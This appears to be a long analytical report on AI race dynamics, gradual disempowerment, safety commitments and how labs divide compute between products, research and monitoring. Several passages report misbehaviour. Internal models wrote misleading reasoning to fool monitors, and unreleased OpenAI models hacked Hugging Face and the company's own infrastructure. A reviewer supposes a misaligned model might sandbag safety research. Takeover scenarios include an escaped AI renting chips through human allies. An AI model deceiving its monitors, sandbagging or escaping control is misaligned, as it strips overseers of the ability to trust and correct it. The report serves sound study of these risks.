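Two rival navies sharing a strait would both be safer if they kept their drone boats in port until they agreed on a signal that means "stop". But a navy that waited alone would give up the strait in the meantime. AI companies face a milder version of this problem, because a company that tests a model for six extra months may lose its customers to one that doesn't. If everyone reasons this way, AI could spread through hospitals, power grids and armies before anyone knows how to make it safe there, even if every executive and general would prefer to go slower. Others argue that unsafe AI is bad business, so competition mostly rewards careful companies.

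### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the losers never finish.

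A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 1, so the other team places no value on the leader winning. If the leader planned on a safety level of 0.6, the other team could win by choosing any level below 0.4. A level just below 0.4 would give it almost a 40 percent chance of success, so it cuts its precautions, and the leader has to respond by cutting its own. This continues until the leader's safety level reaches 0.2. The other team then can't win even with no precautions, so the leader wins the race with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

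With less enmity, the second team gives up sooner. If e is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting the leader win. It could get at most 0.2 by cutting its own precautions enough to win, so it has no reason to try. In general, the leader's safety level is

s = Δ ÷ e,

where Δ is the size of its lead and s can't exceed 1.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
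|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

More competitors usually mean smaller leads. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging teams or building enough trust between them to reduce enmity.

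They also found, to their surprise, that knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If two teams knew neither their own capability nor each other's, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50 percent instead of 67 percent. This complicates AI safety work, because the public tests that researchers use to find out what models can do also let every developer see how far behind it is.

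### How well the model fits AI companies

Nobody can measure safety on a scale from 0 to 1, so the percentages are only illustrations. The model also has one finish line and one winner, which suits a race to superintelligence better than a race to deploy AI widely. In a market, the company in fifth place can still cause a disaster. If ten companies each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing one in a given year, the combined chance would be about 10 percent, regardless of who was ahead. But companies in a market have time to learn from each other's accidents, which the model leaves out.

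A low capability ceiling would eventually end the race to build better models. As companies approached the same limit, the leaders' advantage would shrink, and companies would have to compete on price and on how much they let their models do. The period before that may be worse in one way, because nobody knows whether the race will lead to superintelligence or only to a slightly better model. A company might take a large risk for a chance at superintelligence that it would never take for a slightly better model.

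The assumption I would question first in the model is that precautions slow a team down.

 

If each unit of safety reduced speed by only k units, the leader's safety level would be Δ ÷ (k × e), so halving k would double the safety that a given lead allows. If customers preferred safe systems strongly enough, precautions would help a company win, and competition would make everyone more careful. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about how large k is, which could be very different for a hospital supplier and an army.

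This model assumes that none of the racers wants a disaster, but that their AI could cause one through misaligned goals or a serious malfunction.

### Gradual disempowerment

Competition might also take power away from people without any disaster. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, the conference version of the longer paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. That need weakens as AI replaces people in these roles.

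The economy probably changes first. An insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI because a competitor has done so and cut its prices. The staff lose their wages and their ability to strike, resign or object in a meeting. Once most companies have done the same, ordinary people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want.

People may lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. Such a team may win a contract because it works faster, even if it makes decisions that its human members wouldn't have made by themselves. Important work could then drift away from human values even if a person still approved all of it.

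A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI companies loses much less when citizens stop working or leave. Oil-rich states are a partial comparison, because rulers who can fund themselves from oil have often given their people little say. Norway is an encouraging exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

Beliefs that stopped their followers from working or having children have tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. If AI produces and spreads most culture, it could remove this limit, and a belief could thrive even if it ruined the people who held it.

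Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. The insurance companies can spend their profits on lobbying against limits on automation. A government that depends on their taxes is inclined to side with them, and AI-written news can make the arrangement seem normal. A country that refuses to take part may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and perhaps in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources that could be used for other things.

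This could happen without superintelligence, since AI only has to be a better or cheaper replacement for people. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, argued in an August 2025 interview that it could happen even if every AI faithfully followed the goals of the people operating it. If he is right, the danger doesn't require misaligned AI or people with bad intentions.

### Whether people could lose control of obedient AI

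Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, doubts that people would gradually lose power to AI. People who lose their wages can still own shares and land, and if AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. Davidson expects wealth to become extremely concentrated but stay in human hands. Its owners would also decide which films and news to pay for, and other people would avoid copying anyone visibly harmed by AI-made culture.

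He finds it hardest to believe that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power. They would see it coming if AI advised them honestly, and they are few enough to make a deal. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned but every human loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but most people would be in nearly the same position if only a few people kept it. A retired nurse who has lost all influence over her government may not care much whether a machine or a chief executive has it now. The danger would then depend on some people being willing to keep power for themselves, though they wouldn't have to stage a coup.

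In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that critics answer each problem he raises by pointing to another safeguard. When he points out that people will lose economic power, they answer that the government will redistribute wealth. When he explains why governments might stop caring about people, they answer that democratic values will prevent it. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but the safeguards could all weaken for the same reason.

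Kulveit also asks whom aligned AI would be aligned to. Companies and governments will probably build the most capable systems, so those systems may serve the institution more than any person in it. People formally in charge might still have little control. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. The monarchy is a poor example of losing power unnoticed, however, because British kings lost theirs after opponents executed one and drove another into exile.

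The two sides also disagree about how much good advice would help rivals cooperate. In the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors imagined neighbouring states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. Better diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first. He wasn't sure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

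Past agreements suggest that cooperation between governments depends at least as much on cost as on intelligence. In 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. They have understood climate change for much longer and done much less about it, largely because replacing fossil fuels costs far more than replacing the gas in refrigerators. Lowering that cost takes better engineers rather than smarter diplomats.

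In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in these scenarios every reaction makes matters worse and nobody fights back. He thinks real societies would produce mass movements, hostile laws and serious conflict. People also act on what they expect, as when depositors ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of powerful AI could therefore cause upheaval before powerful AI exists.

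That makes an unnoticed slide less likely, but conflict can also speed up automation, since a government facing riots has a new reason to buy police robots. A strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers, so opposition would be most effective early, when the harm is still hard to see.

### Why buyers may prefer careful companies

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades because organisations change slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of work hours. That figure predates most of the AI agents companies use now, so it is weak evidence about 2026.

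"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Epic, an American health records company, sold hospitals a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted were ones doctors had already found. The failure gives hospitals good reason to be careful with the next tool, but hundreds of them had adopted this one before outsiders showed how badly it worked.

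Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often compete by neglecting safety. They mention steamboats, mines, meatpacking and clothing factories, and say that such races end when regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on tests that would remove a 1 percent chance of a $500 million accident. Skipping the tests saves the company $1 million if the victims bear the cost of an accident, but if the company is liable, it also takes on an average loss of $5 million.

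Liability works less well on small companies. If skipping $1 million of safety tests adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 million in damage, a firm worth $100 million can lose only $100 million of that. Its average loss from skipping the tests is therefore $1 million, the same as the cost of running them. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to pay the full $500 million would charge more for an untested system. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

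Self-driving cars are the best example of safety helping a company compete. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader. Uber had a lax safety culture and sold its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after California suspended its permits. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results. But they discuss only four companies (the fourth is Tesla), and car crashes are unusually easy to see and to blame on someone. By contrast, social media companies did very well with recommendation algorithms whose harms, if critics are right, are slow and spread across millions of users.

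Narayanan and Kapoor also accept an important part of the race argument. They expect that a person who has to approve every AI action will either approve them without real scrutiny or be outcompeted by a less safe system. The monitoring and automatic limits they prefer slow systems down less, so under the race model, companies could use more of them and still compete.

### Whether armies have the same incentives

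Armies want reliable weapons too, but in peacetime they can easily miss serious defects that a carmaker would hear about from its customers within weeks. The American navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had hardly tested with live warheads, partly to save money. The torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy took almost two years of war to fix it.

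The other incentives for caution are also weaker for armies. Foreign civilians can rarely sue the army that bombed them, insurers don't charge armies more for using untested drones, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore doesn't apply to armies, which they never meant it to cover.

Fear of losing a war can also justify risks that no business would take. Suppose two rival governments each believe that keeping people in charge of air defense raises their own chance of defeat by 20 percentage points, and that full automation carries a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic accident. Both would automate, so neither would gain an advantage, and the chance of at least one accident would be about 10 percent. Armstrong and colleagues didn't model enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's triumph, but a government at war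 might well feel that way.

Armies are often slow to adopt software. The Pentagon, for example, has only limited versions of commercial chatbots. But bureaucracy is a less reliable safeguard than caution, because governments tend to cut bureaucracy when a war starts, whether or not the technology is ready.

### How fast AI was spreading in 2026

AI companies have adopted their own products very quickly, though they have delegated writing code much faster than making decisions. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

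People can stay involved and still understand less. If an engineer who used to spend an hour checking a piece of code now has to check 45 times as much in the same time, each piece gets 80 seconds. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports a more reassuring result from a company that had ordered its 802 developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes doubled, and the company later reversed no larger a share of them than before. But companies reverse only the mistakes they notice, and a hidden security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

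Outside the labs, more code hasn't meant much more software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since people still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade someone to use it.

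Buyers don't always put security first. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. They found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The chairs aren't neutral, because they also want to promote American models. A company that runs a model on its own servers also doesn't have to send data to China. But if the chairs are right about removal, a company that chose the cheaper model could be stuck with it even after someone found a serious flaw.

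### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic provided the clearest case in 2026 of competition weakening a safety promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

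Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for published risk reports, outside reviewers and a safety roadmap, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

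The race model partly supports Anthropic's reasoning, but only if there are several competitors. With two teams, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, a leader that insisted on total safety would lose to a rival with a safety level just under 0.8. The chance of disaster would be about 20 percent, compared with 80 percent if the two teams raced. But if a third team were only 0.1 behind the second, those two would race each other, and the chance of disaster would rise to 90 percent. Anthropic has several close competitors, so its position is more like the three-team case.

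The model leaves out the trust a company builds by keeping its promises. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some have concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. If they are right, rivals will find it harder to reach agreements to slow down together. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

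But in the same week, Anthropic kept some limits that hurt its business, refusing the Pentagon's demand to drop its last restrictions on military use. The refusal mainly lost it one large customer, whereas it might have lost its place among the leading developers if it had paused.

### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts rated competition between developers or states as one of the most severe risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards, and a 7 percent chance if there were practical, cost-effective efforts to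 reduce the risk.

The 16.6 percent figure covers "catastrophic" outcomes, defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that, so the figure does not estimate the chance that people lose control of the future. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030.

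The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages. Even with the extra efforts, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which suggests they were reluctant to give very low numbers. Experts also rated only the risks they knew well, and people who study a risk may be unusually worried about it. When all the experts could name their top three concerns, competition wasn't among the five most common choices.

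The fall from 16.6 to 7 percent was one of the largest for any risk. It may mean the experts think governments could slow a race fairly easily, though Saeri and colleagues point out that higher estimates also had more room to fall. They didn't specify the practical efforts, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few new testing rules. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments, and they rated users and the public as the most vulnerable. A developer that slows down by itself bears all the disadvantages of doing so, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

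## What AI is used for in the interim, and whether restricting it is safer

A company that can't slow down alone can still choose what its AI works on. The same thousand copies of a model could answer customers' questions, design drones, help train the next model, repair hospital software or study how to keep AI under control. Every copy needs chips, so assigning more copies to one task leaves fewer for the others. How companies and governments divide this labor in the interim determines which protections exist when a stronger system arrives.

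### Why the order matters

Suppose it would take people ten years of research to build a more dangerous kind of AI and eight years to learn how to control it. They would have two years to spare. If AI made both kinds of research five times as fast, the safeguards would still come first, by about five months. But if AI made development five times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, the dangerous system would arrive after two years and the safeguards after four. This could happen even if the AI doing the research were aligned and no one had bad intentions.

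A company could respond by assigning more AI to the slower work, but this would help some protections more than others. Many copies of a model can search software for flaws at the same time, whereas learning how to give AI the right goals may depend on a few good ideas that extra copies might not find any sooner.

If the capability ceiling is low, the more dangerous system may never be built. The order in which weapons and defenses are developed would still matter, since an army could have AI-designed drones years before the cities they threaten had any protection.

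### Christiano and Yudkowsky on what comes first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the interim period to give people little help. In the disaster he often describes, a single failure is enough for an AI to invent something like nanotechnology and quickly overpower everyone. He doesn't think experiments on AI weak enough to be safe will show how to control AI strong enough to be dangerous. He used to discuss "pivotal acts", such as destroying the world's AI chips, which would stop anyone from building a dangerous system. He now says humanity should stop trying to build superhuman AI until it has found ways to make people smarter.

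Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) argues that this leaves out everything weaker AI would do first. By the time one system could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he expects that other systems will either have transformed research already or "kill humans in more boring ways". Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training should weed out a system that hides its abilities while it waits to strike. He also expects AI to improve itself much as human researchers improve it, gradually and without a special threshold.

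If Christiano is right, AI will become useful for safety research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. AI that could double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up work on alignment. People would still have to check that work, but he thinks checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost any field.

He doesn't think any single act has to save the world. Well-behaved AI could do safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. If well-behaved systems have fixed the easy software flaws and taken the easy profits in financial markets, a hostile one has fewer opportunities to exploit.

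Christiano nevertheless agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could disempower people abruptly. Once AI has a large impact, he expects the world to become unrecognisable within years or even months. He also guesses that having AI-controlled killer robots everywhere would bring the danger forward by less than a year, compared with using AI only for research. Keeping AI out of armies would therefore not delay the danger much by itself. But this assumes that AI keeps getting more capable. If its capability stopped rising just above human level, AI without weapons might never invent a way to get them.

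A critical review of Christiano's post, written for a retrospective on the essays of 2022, takes Yudkowsky's side on many points. The reviewer accepts that AI might improve smoothly but doubts that this would leave much time. Growth that feeds on itself can follow a curve called a hyperbola, and a new method could start on a lower but much steeper one. For example, suppose that after t years AI reaches a level of

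30 ÷ (30 − t)

with ordinary methods, or

3 ÷ (12 − t)

with a method designed for self-improvement. At first the new method reaches only a quarter of the old one's level. After ten years both reach 1.5, but the new method is improving ten times as fast. The formula then gives an explosion after two more years instead of twenty. Real growth would run into limits on chips and electricity, but people who had watched ten years of steady progress could still get very little warning.

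The reviewer also doubts that AI would speed up safety research as much as other AI research. Developers can often measure how capable a model is, and they can train AI to improve that score. They have no equally good measure of whether the model's goals are right. A misaligned system could also fail at safety research on purpose while doing well at work that its developers know how to grade.

Christiano has been right so far that AI would make superhuman contributions before it could overpower anyone. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician at Anthropic prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. But a computer can check a proof, so the result shows how far AI can get in a field where success is easy to measure, which supports the reviewer's worry as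 much as Christiano's hope.

### How much AI research AI was doing in 2026

AI companies rapidly adopted AI for their own research in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that before June the company's researchers worked more total hours than their AI agents. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, or about three quarters of all working hours by this measure.

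The number of hours an agent runs is a poor measure of its contribution, because it can run all night and produce nothing useful. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output. Of the tasks they completed that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. An agent that finishes such a task after two corrections has saved time, but it hasn't replaced a researcher.

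In November, a follow-up to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gave a better measure. Without help, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run models.

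Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The 26 percent isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46 percent, because leading a project is different from finishing a task someone else chose.

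Neither company's figure shows how much of this work made AI safer. OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, as Christiano hopes, but adds that it can't assume safety will keep up with capability.

### Computing power for customers, research and safety

Computing costs give a rough idea of how companies divide their AI between customers and research. Epoch AI worked out the split for three developers, and the table shows the share that went to research at each.

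| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they went public. Epoch AI calls its figures for Anthropic somewhat speculative because they come from press reports of the company's projections. The two Chinese companies also had far fewer customers to serve, so the high proportion they devoted to research may reflect their low sales more than their priorities.

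Anthropic has since grown too fast for the 2025 split to be a good guide. Its computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, and its revenue was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Those expenses cover more than serving customers, so they can't show whether the research share rose or fell.

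Epoch AI's breakdown has no separate category for safety. The best figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which puts monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing power that the monitored models use. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes each word or part of a word and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

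The checks add a fifth to the computing power OpenAI uses for the work it monitors, which is a lot, but they add less than that to its total use if it monitors only some of its work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't say how much of its computing power it monitors. If it monitors a tenth, the checks add 2 percent to its total use, and if it monitors half, they add 10 percent. Monitoring is also only one kind of safety work, and although it can catch a model doing something wrong, it doesn't show how to build a model that wouldn't try to.

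### How prices and contracts steer the work

Most AI goes to whoever will pay for it. OpenAI says it commits capital in stages "against real demand signals", meaning it plans computing power around what customers seem likely to buy. Large companies are the most important customers. The financial research firm Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers provided 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026. They paid an average of about $2.2 million each, while some 40 million smaller customers paid about $230 each.

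Selling AI to the highest bidder is a reasonable way to allocate it among banks and law firms, because each of them gets most of the benefit of what it buys. It works less well for protections that benefit everyone. A waterworks might serve 50,000 people who want its software repaired, but it can offer only what its budget allows. A company that discovers how to make AI safer has a similar problem, since much of the benefit goes to people who never paid for the research.

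Debts and competition can push companies to use more of their AI for products and for research on new models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing for its share sale, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Mowshowitz says the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it fails. He also concludes that it won't slow down alone. A company in that position may care a great deal about safety and still have little computing power to spare for work that neither earns money nor improves its next model.

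Government contracts can change which AI work is profitable. If a defense ministry pays for better targeting, AI companies will work on that, and if it pays for repairs to civilian power grids, they will have a reason to do those too. The US Defense Department expected to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025, according to Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*. One percent of that would be $1.4 billion, about half of what Anthropic spent on computing to serve all its customers that year.

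### A century of military science in ten years

Military research may also speed up without governments ordering it. Pruet and colleagues, writing at OpenAI, think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. A model built to help chemists find battery materials could also help an army's engineers build drones that fly longer.

Submarines illustrate the danger. Several countries rely on them to deter a nuclear attack, because an enemy can't destroy missiles that it can't find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, the field would advance by a century's worth of research by 2040. It would reach a level otherwise expected about fifty years after America's new Columbia-class submarines are due to retire. In 2040, the last of the twelve wouldn't yet have gone on its first deployment.

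The tenfold figure is an assumption chosen to show what is at stake, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A new sensor has to work at sea, and AI can't shorten a year of trials to a month. Pruet and colleagues report some promising work on using AI to find new superconductors, which could make detectors more sensitive, but no confirmed breakthroughs. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them that AI's effect on armed forces depends more on how well those forces absorb it than on the technology. They also quote Narayanan and Kapoor, who warn that AI could slow science if its good predictions let researchers keep using bad theories for longer.

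Fear of a sudden advance in AI could be dangerous even if the advance never came. Pruet and colleagues consider a country that is permanently behind in AI and can either wait or attack its rival's AI programme. Suppose it would lose 30 units of whatever it values by attacking. If AI helps the leader gradually and the weaker country would lose only 10 by waiting, it should wait. But if it believes there is a 50 percent chance of a sudden advance that would make it lose 100, its average loss from waiting is 50, and attacking looks better. Such a war could start even if the AI were aligned and the leader had no plan to harm anyone.

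Secrecy makes such a belief harder to correct. Big military advances used to need many scientists and large test sites, which rival governments could often observe. If AI did more of the work, a country could make an important discovery inside a data centre while its rivals saw only an ordinary building. A company that keeps its best models to itself therefore has to consider how that looks to foreign governments, as well as what criminals would do with the models.

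### Broad release and restriction

Releasing a model widely helps people find its faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10 million tasks. If a developer's staff give it 100,000 tasks a day, they can expect to wait 100 days for the first case. If the public gives it 500 million a day, there will be about 50 cases on the first day. People may learn about the fault much sooner, but about 50 customers will have been harmed, and someone still has to notice. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip.

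Internal use can provide some of these warnings while harming fewer people. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff a model that could work for long periods, and that the model failed in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before letting people use the model again. The company took this as evidence for gradual deployment, because no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do.

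Broad release also gives defenders better tools and keeps a few companies from having the best AI to themselves. But it spreads control less than it seems to. If a hospital uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer can raise the price, change the model or close the account. Only an open-weight model gives its users real control, and nobody can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. Both kinds of release also give attackers the model and make people more dependent on it.

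Restriction keeps a model away from ordinary criminals and gives people more time to prepare. It is most valuable for skills that help attackers much more than defenders, such as designing pathogens. But restriction also leaves the model's power with whoever runs it, and Forethought worries about several routes to a coup, including exclusive access to the best AI.

In a Cold Takes post, Holden Karnofsky argues that restricting human-level AI to a small part of the world's computing power could be even more dangerous than using it widely. He quotes Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If 1 percent of the world's chips ran human-level AI, the other 99 percent could run about a hundred times as many copies. An escaped system would have little competition for those chips and could rent them through human allies.

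This is close to Christiano's point about free energy, but it depends on how people restrict AI. The owners of the other chips might use them for weaker AI and notice if a new customer suddenly wanted half of them. Governments could also require large data centres to check who rents their chips and for what. A rule that covers only the leading developers would do much less, because the five best-resourced ones together used under half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

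Karnofsky also starts by assuming that the AI is hostile. If so, wide use fills the chips with other hostile systems, which might help the escaped one instead of competing with it. Keeping AI scarce is riskier than spreading it only if most of the widely used systems would be loyal, or at least unwilling to help the escaped one. People who aren't sure of this have more reason to control both AI and spare computing power than to spread AI as fast as they can.

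### The November 2026 debate over internal models

In November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether to release their strongest models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could fix this. Others wanted to keep future models inside the companies, or to stop training new ones.

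Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist, so the article can't show what most employees believed. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had publicly said something similar in *An Alien Mind*, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He thinks supervising models by reading their written reasoning is becoming harder, partly because they can do more thinking without writing it down. Mills's sources said that some internal models even wrote misleading reasoning to satisfy their monitors.

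Keeping such a model internal would stop outsiders from misusing it. It would protect much less against a misaligned model, because the company would still be running it on powerful computers and using it for research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI had already shown this in the summer, when its unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's agents also compromised its own research infrastructure.

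After the hack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. In August it found early evidence that a model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it let researchers use Astra only in more secure systems. Over the next week, the computing power for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) says the computing power "moved rather than stopped". Other models took up about 85 percent of what was freed, so the total for that kind of training fell by only about 2 percent.

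A company that stopped releasing its best models could see a similar shift on a much larger scale. It would have spare chips that it had planned to use for customers, and it would be most tempted to use them to build the next model. Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to strong models and a large budget for running them could already increase a developer's lead. Internal-only use might therefore speed up the most dangerous research while making its progress harder for outsiders to see.

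Money would limit how far companies could restrict their models, because they can't pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power with models they never sell. Mills describes a compromise in which companies keep the model in-house but sell products based on it for business, science or mathematics. A drug company could buy a promising molecule but couldn't ask the model for a computer virus. But if the developer chose every product, it would decide which problems the world's best AI worked on, and few outsiders could study the model for faults.

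Internal-only use would be a much better safeguard if it came with limits on research. OpenAI took a small step in this direction by choosing to move its safety and alignment work to its new secure systems before most other work. A company could go further by reserving for safety research a fixed share of any computing power it withheld from customers. It could also let outside inspectors see what its strongest models were doing, so that rival governments and its own employees wouldn't have to guess.

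### Giving defenders a head start

Staged release is a compromise between keeping a model secret and giving it to everyone. The developer first lets security teams, hospitals and power companies use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and then releases it more widely. This lets them put defenses in place before attackers have the same tools. Staged release works better for software than for biology, where defenses take much longer to build.

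Staged release requires someone to choose who counts as a defender. An army might want early access to protect its networks, then use the same model to break into an enemy's. A large bank is easier to include than a thousand small utilities, because it has security staff and probably already has a contract with the developer. If the developer invites only its best customers, staged release gives another advantage to organisations that were already well defended.

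Every organisation on the list is also a possible source of leaks. If 50 organisations had copies of the model and each had an independent 1 percent chance of losing it in any month, the chance of at least one leak within three months would be

1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 0.78,

or 78 percent. The developer can reduce this danger by keeping the model on its own servers. A thief who stole a password could then misuse an account until the developer closed it, but wouldn't have a permanent copy.

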